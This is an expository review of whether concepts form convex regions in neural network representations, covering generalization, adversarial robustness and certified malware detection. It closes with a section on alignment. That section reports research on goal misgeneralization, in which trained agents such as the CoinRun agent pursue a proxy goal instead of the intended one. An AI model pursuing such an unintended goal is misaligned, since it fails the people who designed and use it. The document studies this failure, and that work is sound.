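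Park did not offer a similar defence of the simplices, and said the contribution there was to define vectors with a length, from which polytopes follow. Even an arbitrary category, such as toasters and penguins, has a polytope, so having one is not evidence that a concept is natural. The theory does make a testable prediction, that the words of each category gather at its corner of the polytope, and Park reports that in practice they are slightly scattered.

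The right angles that survive may come from patterns in which words appear near each other in text, as Nava and Wyart (2026) argue in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They find that words closer together in WordNet's tree appear together more often. On their fitted curve, the measure of co-occurrence falls by about 71 per cent with each further step along the tree. For an idealized tree with this property, they prove that the main directions of variation separate broad branches before narrow ones. Among organisms, for example, plants separate from animals first, then birds from fish and flowers from trees.

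They found this pattern in both Gemma 2B and word2vec, a much simpler method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence alone. A flat boundary can therefore separate animal words from plant words even if the model has no special mechanism for hierarchies.

All of this concerns the fixed word vectors at a model's output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) studied intermediate layers and included multi-word names such as Babe Ruth. They derived a vector for each parent category and assigned each name to the parent whose vector had the largest product with the name's activation. Like a linear readout, this rule gives every category a convex region by design, so the empirical finding is how accurately it classifies names. In Llama 3.1 8B, it correctly classified 72 per cent of organisms, 68 per cent of places and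 52 per cent of research topics in branches of the hierarchy not used for training.

The vectors also affected what the model wrote. Subtracting the vector for "part of France" from the activation for Paris and adding the one for "part of Germany" should make the model place Paris in Germany. Such edits worked for 67 per cent of places but only 35 per cent of research topics. In one failure, the model still described LeBron James as a basketball player after an edit meant to make it describe him as a tennis player.

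### Concepts as lists of attributes

Gärdenfors describes APPLE by its colour, shape and taste, whereas Park's ANIMAL vector depends only on which words name animals. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026), like Gärdenfors, defines concepts by their attributes. Each attribute, such as "has feathers", is a direction with a threshold, and a concept is the region where all of its attributes hold. If BIRD requires "can fly", "has feathers" and "lays eggs", and EAGLE also requires "can hunt", then EAGLE's region lies inside BIRD's. Adding conditions can only shrink a region, so a hierarchy of concepts becomes a set of nested convex regions.

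Any two concepts in such a system have a "meet", the region where the attributes of both hold, and a "join", the narrowest concept in the system that covers both. Joins suit the convexity criterion well because, unlike unions, they are always convex. The join of SPARROW and ROBIN is a wider region such as SONGBIRD, which also includes birds that are neither. The concepts and these two operations form a mathematical structure called a lattice.

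The regions in Xiong's theory are normally unbounded. If the attributes are independent enough, one can shift the origin so that all the boundaries pass through it, and each concept becomes a cone. Doubling an activation vector that represents an eagle then always gives another vector that represents an eagle.

Xiong tested the theory on five parts of WordNet, using attributes that GPT-4o chose and assigned. One test was whether a single flat cut could separate the things that have an attribute from those that lack it. Another used the attributes to predict which concepts are subtypes of others. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B and combine precision (the share of positive answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that are found).

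| | Animals | Plants | Food | Events | Cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes, fitted directions | 82.5% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 71.5% | 75.0% |
| Attributes, random directions | 45.3% | 47.3% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 50.1% |
| "Is a kind of", fitted directions | 77.1% | 70.4% | 75.4% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| "Is a kind of", random directions | 47.3% | 47.6% | 33.3% | 50.2% | 49.8% |

Attributes of physical things fit half-spaces better than attributes of events and thoughts do, though the gap is smaller in larger models. Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B gave similar results, except that for plants, Mistral's fitted directions predicted "is a kind of" relations less well than a cruder method based on averages (57.1 against 60.5 per cent).

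These scores show that flat boundaries work fairly well. Curved ones might work better, but Xiong compared the fitted directions only with simpler rules. A strict list of attributes also has trouble with exceptions. Penguins cannot fly, so they fall outside the example region for BIRD, whereas a prototype theory can count them as atypical birds.

The evidence for meets and joins is weaker. Xiong's method gives "horse", "pony" and "stallion" as the best candidates for the meet of HORSE and ZEBRA, but the meet should be empty because no animal is both. The formula may be part of the problem, because it scores a meet by taking the lower of the two concepts' values on each attribute. This keeps the attributes they share, which define a broader concept, such as HOOFED ANIMAL, instead of a narrower one. Xiong's scores for meets and joins beat both baselines, but they may reflect closeness in meaning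 more than logical relations.

### Adding up weighted averages

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis, an account with bounded regions, and cite Gärdenfors as one of its sources. The hypothesis starts from attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different words or image patches. The vector that the network keeps for each patch is called a token.

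An attention head computes a "value" vector v₁, v₂ and so on for each token. To update a token, it gives every value vector a weight and outputs the weighted sum:

y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

In attention, softmax produces the weights on the value vectors, so the weights are all positive and add up to 1. The output is therefore a weighted average of the value vectors and must lie in their convex hull. If the value vectors are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the output always lies inside the triangle with those corners.

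A layer has several heads. The network passes each head's output through a linear map, which turns a hull into another hull, and then adds the results. The sum can be any point of one hull plus any point of another, and the set of all such sums is the Minkowski sum of the hulls. For example, if one head's outputs range along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 0) and another's along the line from (0, 0) to (0, 2), the Minkowski sum is a rectangle 3 units wide and 2 high. Minkowski sums of convex sets are convex because the midpoint of any two sums is itself the sum of one midpoint from each set.

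Fel and colleagues suggest that whole activations have this structure. On their hypothesis, archetypes come in groups, and a token's activation is a sum of weighted averages, one from each of only a few groups. A patch of a rabbit's fur might be close to "rabbit" among the animals, "brown" among the colours and "fluffy" among the textures. The groups resemble Gärdenfors's domains, with a convex region in each.

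The theorem about attention covers less than this. Like the convexity of classes at a linear readout, it follows from the design of the network and holds even for random weights. The value vectors depend on the image, so each image has its own hulls, and the proof doesn't show that their corners are the same across images. It also doesn't cover the non-linear steps between attention layers. Fel and colleagues allow different inputs to use different groups of archetypes, so the set of all activations is a union of convex pieces, and such a union need not be convex.

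### What DINOv2's tokens look like

The evidence comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. Fel and colleagues first analysed it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 32,000 directions, and the autoencoder used at most eight for each token.

Many of the directions were more closely aligned than random vectors would be, and some formed opposite pairs, such as white shirts and black shirts, whereas the linear hypothesis describes features as nearly perpendicular and independent. Another type, called "Elsewhere" concepts, responded to every part of an image except a certain object, such as a rabbit, but only if the image contained that object.

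Fel and colleagues then compared two routes between pairs of tokens. Straight lines soon moved away from all real tokens, while shortest paths through a nearest-neighbour graph stayed close. They take this as a sign that tokens lie on polytopes and that the paths run along their faces. But a graph path goes from one real token to the next, so it could hardly move far from real tokens. The straight-line result is a problem for the hypothesis, because a Minkowski sum of convex sets is convex. If tokens filled such a sum, straight lines between them would stay close to other tokens, so at best the tokens occupy only part of it.

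For a more direct test, Fel and colleagues used archetypal analysis, a method from 1994 that describes each data point as a weighted average of a few archetypes, which are themselves weighted averages of data points. With about ten archetypes per image, it rebuilt the tokens as accurately as the sparse autoencoder did, even though its reconstructions can never leave the convex hull of the data. However, it used new archetypes for every image, while the autoencoder used one dictionary for all of them. Ten archetypes also span at most nine dimensions, and Fel and colleagues show separately that the tokens of a single image vary in only a few. A fairer comparison would be with a method that can choose any nine dimensions for each image and doesn't have to stay in a hull. If archetypes did nearly as well, the hull would be a real feature of the data.

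The archetypes also fell into clusters that tended to be active together, as expected if they come in groups. Fel and colleagues call all these results "compatible evidence, not proof" because other structures could produce them. DINOv2 may also be a favourable case, because its training compares images with 128,000 learned prototypes, which encourages mixtures of landmarks. Other networks have no such prototypes.

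Even if the hypothesis is true, the activations at one layer are not enough to determine which groups of archetypes produced them. A regular hexagon, for instance, is the Minkowski sum of a triangle and the same triangle upside down, and also of three line segments. Someone who saw only the hexagon could not tell whether the network had two concepts with three archetypes each or three concepts with two each. Fel and colleagues suggest looking at the attention weights and earlier layers, where the parts are still separate.

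### Drawing samples from a concept

The hypotheses make different predictions about steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its output. If concepts have archetypes, steering should work best when the activation reaches one and get worse beyond it. Fel and colleagues point out that steering along a direction often stops helping, or backfires, when researchers make too large a change. But this doesn't rule out the view that concepts are directions, because any large change may take an activation outside the range that later layers can handle.

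*MaxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares several shapes, such as lines, flat subspaces and curves, as accounts of concepts in four language models. The method fits a shape to a model's activations for a concept such as ANIMALS or DAYS. It then picks random points from the shape, mixes each into the model's activations and lets the model continue a neutral prompt. A good shape for ANIMALS should make the model write only about animals, and about many kinds, not just mammals.

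Flat subspaces that did not have to pass through the origin steered the model more reliably than single directions and covered more of each concept. Most of the advantage came from the subspace's position rather than the directions it contained. For concepts with an order, such as the days of the week, curves did about as well as the best methods. None of the methods consistently beat prompting the model.

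Location matters a great deal, which favours regions over bare directions. The researchers kept their samples within the usual range of activations, but a flat subspace extends without limit, so the result does not show that the regions are bounded. They did not test convex hulls of archetypes. Adding these to the benchmark would test the Minkowski hypothesis on something other than token reconstruction.

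### When context moves a concept

The accounts so far give each concept one fixed shape, but the activation for "banana" differs between a sentence about its taste and one about a typical situation involving bananas. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found that such changes in context do not move every word by the same amount in the same direction, so one cannot recover a fixed region by subtracting a single shift.

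Researchers studied 23 language models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. For about a thousand words, they compared the activation after a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", with the activations after prompts about the word's category, sensory properties, typical situations, emotional associations or general knowledge. The most important single direction accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance in these differences.

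In the four models Hu and colleagues examined most closely, context moved words less when they had many close neighbours in meaning (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32). Concrete words deviated less from the average direction than abstract ones did (−0.21 to −0.41). The pattern was similar enough across models that they could partly predict how a word would move in one model from which words moved alike in another. They conclude that the relations between concepts are stable, while context moves each concept in its own way.

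A fixed region could still represent a concept if it were large enough to cover every position the concept takes in different contexts. Abstract concepts might need especially large regions, which would be more likely to overlap with others. The region for a concept such as JUSTICE might then give little information about what the word means in a particular sentence.

Alternatively, the region could change with the context. Gärdenfors allows this, because context changes the weights of his dimensions. New weights stretch the whole space, which keeps convex regions convex but moves different concepts differently. If the first axis doubles and the second triples, a concept at (1, 0) moves one unit along the first axis and a concept at (0, 1) moves two units along the second. The finding that concepts move in different directions and by different amounts is therefore compatible with convex concepts,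 as long as each context applies a single affine map to the whole space.

Hu and colleagues asked only whether one direction could account for the shifts, so they did not test that condition. One could test it by fitting an affine map for each context to some of the words and checking whether it predicts how the others shift. Held-out words are necessary because, in a space of several thousand dimensions, an affine map can usually fit any shifts of a thousand words exactly.

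## What convexity guarantees about new inputs

If the region for a class is convex, every point between two of its members gets the same label. The same is true of any weighted average of three members, because one can average two of them and then average the result with the third without leaving the region. Repeating this with more members shows that a convex region contains the convex hull of its known members, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

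Convexity guarantees that a new input landing between two points labeled "cat" will also be labeled "cat", but that label may be wrong. Suppose a network represents each animal by a single number, puts its training cats at 2 and 6, and labels everything from 1 to 9 as a cat. A fox that lands at 4 will be labeled a cat, and a real cat that lands at 10 will not. The region would still be convex if it ended at 6.5 or at 12, so convexity does not ensure that the boundary is in the right place. It also does not ensure that a new cat will land near the training cats.

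### How often new inputs fall between old ones

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in spaces of more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a 1988 theorem about N points drawn uniformly at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that one more point falls inside the hull of the others tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. As a rough guide, this threshold is 51 points in 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion in 100.

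Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512-dimensional representations of a network pretrained on the ImageNet photographs, picked 10, 20 or 30 coordinates at random, and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images:

| Images | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR) | 92% | 21% | 0% |
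| ImageNet photographs | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Adding coordinates can move a point out of the hull but never into it, so the shares for all 512 must be lower still. An untrained network gave similar figures for ImageNet (91, 30 and 3 per cent). These counts also use the hull of all the training images, whereas the convexity guarantee covers only the smaller hull of a single class. Because networks still classify new photographs well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying inside the hull is a poor indicator of whether a model will generalize.

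Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that representations have far fewer effective dimensions than coordinates. Suppose all inputs land on a quarter-circle, with training examples at its ends, (1, 0) and (0, 1). A new input halfway along the arc, at (0.71, 0.71), lies between the examples when measured by angle, but it is not on the straight line that joins them.

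To find such hidden coordinates, Bonnasse-Gahot trained an autoencoder to compress the 128 activations of a network's last hidden layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct the activations from them. For both digits and small photographs, four or eight numbers were enough to keep the network's accuracy. In these compressed spaces, the vast majority of test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images.

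However, this reply does not restore the guarantee. Softmax makes the classes convex in the original 128-dimensional layer, but new inputs lie between old ones in the compressed space, where the classes need not be convex because the autoencoder is non-linear.

Bonnasse-Gahot also found that being near the training data matters more than being inside its hull. When each image was represented by 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, so the two effects could be compared. The distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the network would classify an image correctly, while the effect of being inside the hull varied between networks and datasets. Most new images may be close enough to the training data to be classified correctly. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that test images lie outside the hull of the training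 images but much closer to it than random data.

Other evidence suggests that the effective number of dimensions falls. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, estimated how many directions of variation within a class matter for separating it from other classes. In the image network AlexNet, the number fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last feature layer, but it hardly fell in an untrained copy. Still, a class with 20 important directions also varies slightly in others, which can be enough to put a point outside the hull.

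Some new inputs differ from the training data in a direction along which the training data did not vary at all. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls this "hyperpolation", to distinguish it from going further in a familiar direction. A night scene might be an example if all the training photographs show daylight. Convexity does not limit how far a class extends in the new direction.

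Whether an input lies between others also depends on the coordinates, as it did with grue. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares models that learn the function sin x from a limited range of x. Larger values lie outside the training range if the model receives x, but if it receives sin x and cos x, every value lies on the same circle as the training examples. Both versions fit the training data equally well, so we cannot tell from the data which coordinates to use.

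### Small changes that move a representation a long way

An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly to change a network's answer. Such examples exist even for networks whose class regions in the final representation space are all convex. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, studied image networks after very long training, when the representations of each class shrink towards a single point. These points end up equally far apart, and the network in effect assigns each image to the nearest one. The classes then form a Voronoi partition, as in prototype theory, and every region is convex.

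Su and colleagues changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice. Attacks of this kind can reduce an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. When the researchers aimed the attack at a particular class, the image's representation moved almost exactly to the centre of that class, while the class regions stayed where they were.

Convexity limits the shape of a region in the final space, but not how much the earlier layers magnify a small change in the input. Suppose the input is a single number, those layers multiply it by 100, and the CAT region contains every result below 1. An input of 0.005 becomes 0.5 and is classified as a cat, while 0.015 becomes 1.5 and is not. The largest factor by which a map can stretch a distance is its Lipschitz constant, which here is 100.

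One remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images instead of the originals. In the networks that Su and colleagues trained this way, original and altered images gathered around the same class centres, though less tightly than in ordinary networks. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives an upper bound on how robust any classifier can be, with or without such a remedy, when the images are generated from underlying factors such as lighting and the features of objects. The classifiers that reach this bound have flat boundaries in the space of factors, but even they remain vulnerable.

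In raw pixel space, classes have a simpler shape than one might expect, though they are not convex. In 2018, Fawzi and colleagues joined pairs of images with the same label by paths that stayed within the class, which suggested that each class forms one connected region. Near real images, the region's boundary was flat in most directions. The network was easiest to fool in the few directions in which the boundary curved.

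Connectedness may partly follow from a network's design. *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018) proves that, with suitable activation functions, a network whose hidden layers are no wider than its input can produce only connected regions. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) describes taking loops of images that share a label and filling them with patches of other images that have the same label, which would be impossible if the loop ran around a hole. This suggests that the regions have no holes, but it doesn't show that they are convex, since a horseshoe has no holes either.

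### A case in which convexity yields a proof

Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, built a classifier whose convexity protects it against small changes to the input. They designed it for tasks such as malware detection, where attackers want malware to pass as harmless but never the reverse. The network turns a file x into features φ(x), computes a score g(φ(x)), and classifies the file as malware if the score is above 0. The function g is convex, so between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them.

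A convex function also never falls below its tangent. If z stands for the features of the original file and z′ for those of an altered one, then

g(z′) ≥ g(z) + ∇g(z)·(z′ − z)

where ∇g(z) is the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. The last term is lowest when the change points directly against the gradient, so

g(z′) ≥ g(z) − |∇g(z)|·|z′ − z|

The right-hand side stays positive as long as the change |z′ − z| is smaller than g(z)/|∇g(z)|. If the score is 2 and the gradient has length 4, no change smaller than 2/4 = 0.5 can cause the malware to be classified as harmless.

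This radius applies to the features. Dividing it by the Lipschitz constant of the feature map φ gives the radius for the input. For photographs of cats and dogs, Pfrommer and colleagues used each pixel's difference from the average and the absolute value of that difference as features. This map stretches Euclidean distances by a factor of at most √2, so a radius of 0.5 in the features becomes 0.35 in the input.

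The function g(z) = z² − 2 gives these numbers at z = 2, where the score is 2 and the slope is 4. The certificate covers everything between 1.5 and 2.5. The score stays positive down to 1.41, so the certificate is correct but conservative. The harmless class is the convex region from −1.41 to 1.41, and the malware class is everything outside it, in two separate pieces.

The certificate thus covers points outside a convex set, because a flat boundary can separate any such point from the whole set. For a point inside, the tangent gives a lower limit on the score, but a certificate would need an upper limit. If CAT were the convex class, this method would certify that an input is not a cat. The convex class is also convex only in feature space, unless the features are the inputs themselves.

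With an ordinary linear readout, one can calculate the distance from a representation inside a convex region to the nearest boundary. Converting this distance into a radius around the input within which the classification cannot change requires the Lipschitz constant of all the earlier layers together. Pfrommer and colleagues note that for most networks this constant is too large to give a useful radius.

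Pfrommer and colleagues' own method certified a malware file in about 0.003 seconds, compared with nearly two minutes for methods that classify many randomly altered copies. If the radius is 10, measured by adding up the changes to all the bytes, the file will still be detected after an attacker rewrites any ten bytes. The researchers do not expect much immediate practical effect, because an attacker can also reorder unrelated instructions, which changes many bytes at once.

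Restricting a network to convex functions can make it fit the training data less well. In the CIFAR training data, no image of a cat or a dog is a weighted average of images of the other animal. A convex region could therefore hold all the images of one animal and none of the other, and Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a suitable network exists. But when they trained one without the extra features, it classified only 73.4 per cent of the training images correctly. High dimensions make it easier for a convex region to fit the training data, but they also keep new images outside the convex hull of the training images.

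### New combinations of familiar concepts

Compositional generalization is the ability to recognize familiar concepts in new combinations, such as a person lying on a cat when a model has only seen cats lying on people. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) worked out what properties a model's representations must have for this ability if linear readouts identify the concepts.

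Suppose a network puts a red square at (0, 0), a red circle at (3, 0) and a blue square at (0, 2). If changing red to blue always shifts the position by the same amount, a blue circle will be at (3, 2). This point is outside the triangle formed by the other three, so convexity does not determine its colour. But training tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, which here is the horizontal line at height 1. The blue circle is above this line, on the same side as the blue square, so it is correctly labelled blue.

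Now suppose that changing red to blue moves a representation by (−2, 2), which is no longer perpendicular to the change of shape. The blue square is then at (−2, 2) and the blue circle at (1, 2). The widest-margin boundary passes through (−1, 1), and a point (a, b) counts as blue if b − a is greater than 2. For the blue circle, b − a is only 1, so the readout mislabels it as red. This happens even though RED and BLUE are both half-planes, and therefore convex, and the readout labels all three training examples correctly.

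Uselis and colleagues prove the general result for concepts with two values each. They require the readouts to be correct for every combination and to give the same probabilities no matter which permitted set of examples they were trained on. Each representation must then be a sum of vectors, one per concept, and changes in different concepts must be perpendicular. Most applications don't need identical probabilities, so a model that only roughly fits this geometry may still generalize well.

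Existing models have part of this structure. Models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale where 1 means that sums of concept vectors reproduce the representations perfectly. A random baseline scored 0.12 to 0.42. The average cosine between changes in different concepts was about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. When Uselis and colleagues trained readouts on 10 per cent of the combinations, models with higher scores identified the concepts in unseen combinations more accurately. Convexity cannot explain the difference in accuracy, because linear readouts give every model convex regions.

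### Unfamiliar classes and shifted images

A linear readout divides the whole space among its classes, so every unfamiliar image falls into one of their regions. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, gave two older ImageNet networks microscope images and pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art. Neither is an ImageNet class, and the networks assigned both kinds of image many unrelated labels.

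Ponde and colleagues measured how coherent each class was inside the networks by averaging the activations for 100 of its images and calculating how far individual images departed from that average. Rangoli and microscope images departed from their class averages much more than images of cats, dogs and cars did. Roads in Turkey also fitted the average for Indian roads less well than other Indian roads did, whereas standing cats fitted the average for sleeping cats as well as other sleeping cats did. Class structure therefore weakened under some shifts but not others. However, microscope images may simply vary more than pictures of cats, and the measure does not test convexity, because a widely spread class can still be convex.

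*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports a similar contrast for handwritten digits. It describes each image by how the network's output would change if the network's weights changed slightly. After the network was trained on the digits 0 to 4, images of those digits formed separate clusters, while images of 5 to 9 remained mixed together.

Models with less tightly compressed classes can adapt better to new classes. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues compared pairs of ImageNet models that had the same architecture but were trained differently. They predicted that the model with less compressed classes would adapt better to new ones, such as kinds of flower or aircraft, and were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent). Choosing the model with the higher ImageNet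 accuracy was right only 37 per cent of the time. A class whose members land on nearly the same point would normally get an excellent convexity score, so a high score could be a sign that a model will adapt poorly to new classes. The pattern did not extend to corrupted images of familiar classes, for which ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether convexity scores predict accuracy on data unlike the training data. Researchers have compared the scores with accuracy after fine-tuning, and Dorszewski and colleagues compared them with human judgements, but neither comparison involves such data. In the closest study, *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hazratian and Zia (2026) saved copies of an image network throughout its training and built a nearest-neighbour graph for each class. Copies with less complex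 graphs were more accurate on a new test set, with a rank correlation of −0.88 between complexity and accuracy.

The graph convexity score measures whether paths pass through other classes, but each of their graphs contains only one class, so no path can. The average length of the activation vectors predicted accuracy slightly better (−0.91), and the copy that the complexity measure selected was apparently the last one. A direct test would measure convexity before the final layer in many fully trained networks and check whether it predicts accuracy on shifted images, after controlling for ordinary accuracy and for how tightly each class clusters.

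## Whether convex concepts would make trained goals generalize

Besides sorting inputs into classes, a trained system may pursue a goal. If the goal depends on a concept, such as COIN or HONEST, then how the concept applies to new cases affects what the system does in them. Convexity could therefore matter for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend. Nobody seems to have published a full argument for this, but one can piece it together from claims that different people have made:

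1. A trained system's goal refers to a concept that the system has learned.
2. This concept is close to a human one, and it is convex in the system's representation space.
3. Convexity settles how the concept applies to cases unlike the training data.
4. Therefore the goal extends to those cases as its designers intended.

### Where the premises come from

Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, considers an AI ordered to stay inside "this lead box here". The order works only if the AI and its designers agree on the limits of the box. Sotala suggests that there may be a best way to organize a given kind of data for a given task, so people and machines would tend to arrive at similar concepts. As evidence, he cites networks that placed pictures of cats near the word "cat" without having been trained on any pictures of cats. He concedes that networks trained on human language could hardly avoid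 picking up human distinctions. He proposes checking an AI's concepts by matching its activations to people's brain activity for some concepts and testing whether the match holds for others.

Later in the same series, Sotala adopts Gärdenfors's definition of concepts as regions and, without using convexity, raises a problem. Suppose a rectangle on a map marks where a robot may go, and the robot then learns to fly. The rectangle is convex, but it doesn't specify how high the permitted area reaches. Courts faced the same question about land ownership when aeroplanes arrived.

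The first two premises also draw partly on research on concept alignment. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, analyse how a system that doesn't share people's concepts can misjudge their values when it infers them from their actions. For example, someone may take the long way home because she doesn't know that a gate is open. An observer who assumes that she knows will wrongly conclude that she prefers the longer walk. Inferring her concepts and values together helps avoid such errors, and people in experiments reasoned similarly. But a system that shares our concepts may still pursue the wrong one.

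According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth proposed, many kinds of mind will settle on the same abstractions, and most human concepts are close to them. An abstraction here is a short summary that keeps what matters for predicting effects at a distance. AISafety.info gives the example of a wheel. An exact description would take more than 10²⁶ numbers, but its shape, its rotation and a few other properties are enough to predict how it affects other things. The hypothesis supports the first half of premise 2 but implies nothing about the shape of a concept's region.

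The philosopher Martin Peterson comes closest to connecting convexity with goals. He represents moral principles as Voronoi cells around typical cases, and these cells are convex if distance is Euclidean. He recommends this method for building values into autonomous systems.

### The coin and the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, which makes a network more likely to repeat actions that led to a reward. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand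 end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

Similar things happened in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases, so it had followed the colour rather than the shape.

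Two numbers can describe each attempt at CoinRun. The first is 1 if the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if it reached the right-hand end and 0 otherwise. Training supplies successes at (1, 1) and failures at (0, 0). The goal of reaching the coin is the half-plane where the first number is at least ½, and the goal of reaching the end is the half-plane where the second is at least ½. Both goals are convex and fit the training data perfectly, but they disagree about (1, 0), where the agent takes a coin in the middle of the level and stops. The known successes all lie at (1, 1), so their convex hull is that single point, and convexity does not guarantee that any other point counts as a success.

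A preference for the widest margin doesn't help either. The widest-margin boundary between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is the line where the two numbers add up to 1, and (1, 0) lies on it. If the network represents the end of the level more strongly, as 3 instead of 1, the success moves to (1, 3), and a point (a, b) counts as a success if a + 3b is greater than 5. Reaching only the coin then scores 1 and reaching only the end scores 9, so the system has learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues similarly expect systems to learn substitutes for the intended goal when these are easier to learn or occur more often.

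More varied training can separate the two goals. A success at (1, 0) and a failure at (0, 1) would rule out the goal of reaching the end. In the game, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coin's position varied only within the rightmost 20 per cent of the level during training, and the agent then found coins anywhere. Most of the new positions lay outside the training range, so interpolation between familiar positions cannot explain the agent's success.

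A little variety in training is not always enough to make the intended goal generalize. In the maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

The CoinRun agent also casts doubt on premise 1, because it is hard to say what its goal was. Its network had an "actor", which chose actions, and a "critic", which estimated future reward. The critic's estimates were highest at the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. The actor's choices therefore favoured a direction rather than the place the critic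 rated highest, although the two parts had been trained together.

### Asking people which goal they meant

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the task of extending a goal to new situations "concept extrapolation". In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* on AXRP, he describes an AI that gets rewards for pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" on them. Once the AI can edit the text, it can put "happy" on pictures of unsmiling people. The smile and the word had always occurred together before, so the AI should now work out several candidates for what the reward was about.

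Many features may fit the same training data. In Armstrong's example, each picture shows either two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit would also sort the pictures correctly. Unlabelled pictures show which distinctions matter. If some have a zero above a one, the system needs to consider the top and bottom digits separately, but it can still treat each digit as a whole.

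Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to the game CoinRun. After ordinary training, their agent explored 50 levels without reward, with the coin in random places. An algorithm compared images from these levels with those from training and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to getting the coin and going right. A person looked at one typical image for each candidate and picked the one that showed the intended goal. The agent then trained on the new levels with the chosen candidate as its reward.

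| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| Pursues the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Pursues the candidate a person chose | 71.7% |

An agent can get many coins simply by running into them, so the first row is the right baseline. Ordinary training beat it by less than 4 percentage points, possibly because the agent had learned to avoid obstacles. The person's choice raised the lead to 16 points. The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and other researchers cannot easily check the method because the algorithm is proprietary. But the experiment shows that convexity leaves the choice of goal undecided. The unlabelled levels revealed that the two goals could require different behaviour, and a person had to choose between them.

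### Which goal training favours

Without a person to choose, the outcome depends partly on which behaviours happen to go along with reward. Biologists use the Price equation to calculate how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, applied to training, it is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z measures the trait in one attempt, w is the factor by which training multiplies the probability of that attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. Suppose half of an agent's attempts succeed and become 1.2 times as likely, while the other half fail and become 0.8 times as likely. If the agent runs right in 80 per cent of the successes and 40 per cent of the failures, the share of attempts in which it runs right goes from 60 to 64 per cent, even if running right did nothing to cause the successes.

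*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation of this effect. Reward depended only on an action's quality, but a separate trait was correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation closely matched the change. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, whatever its correlation with reward. The equation does not depend on whether a trait forms a convex region.

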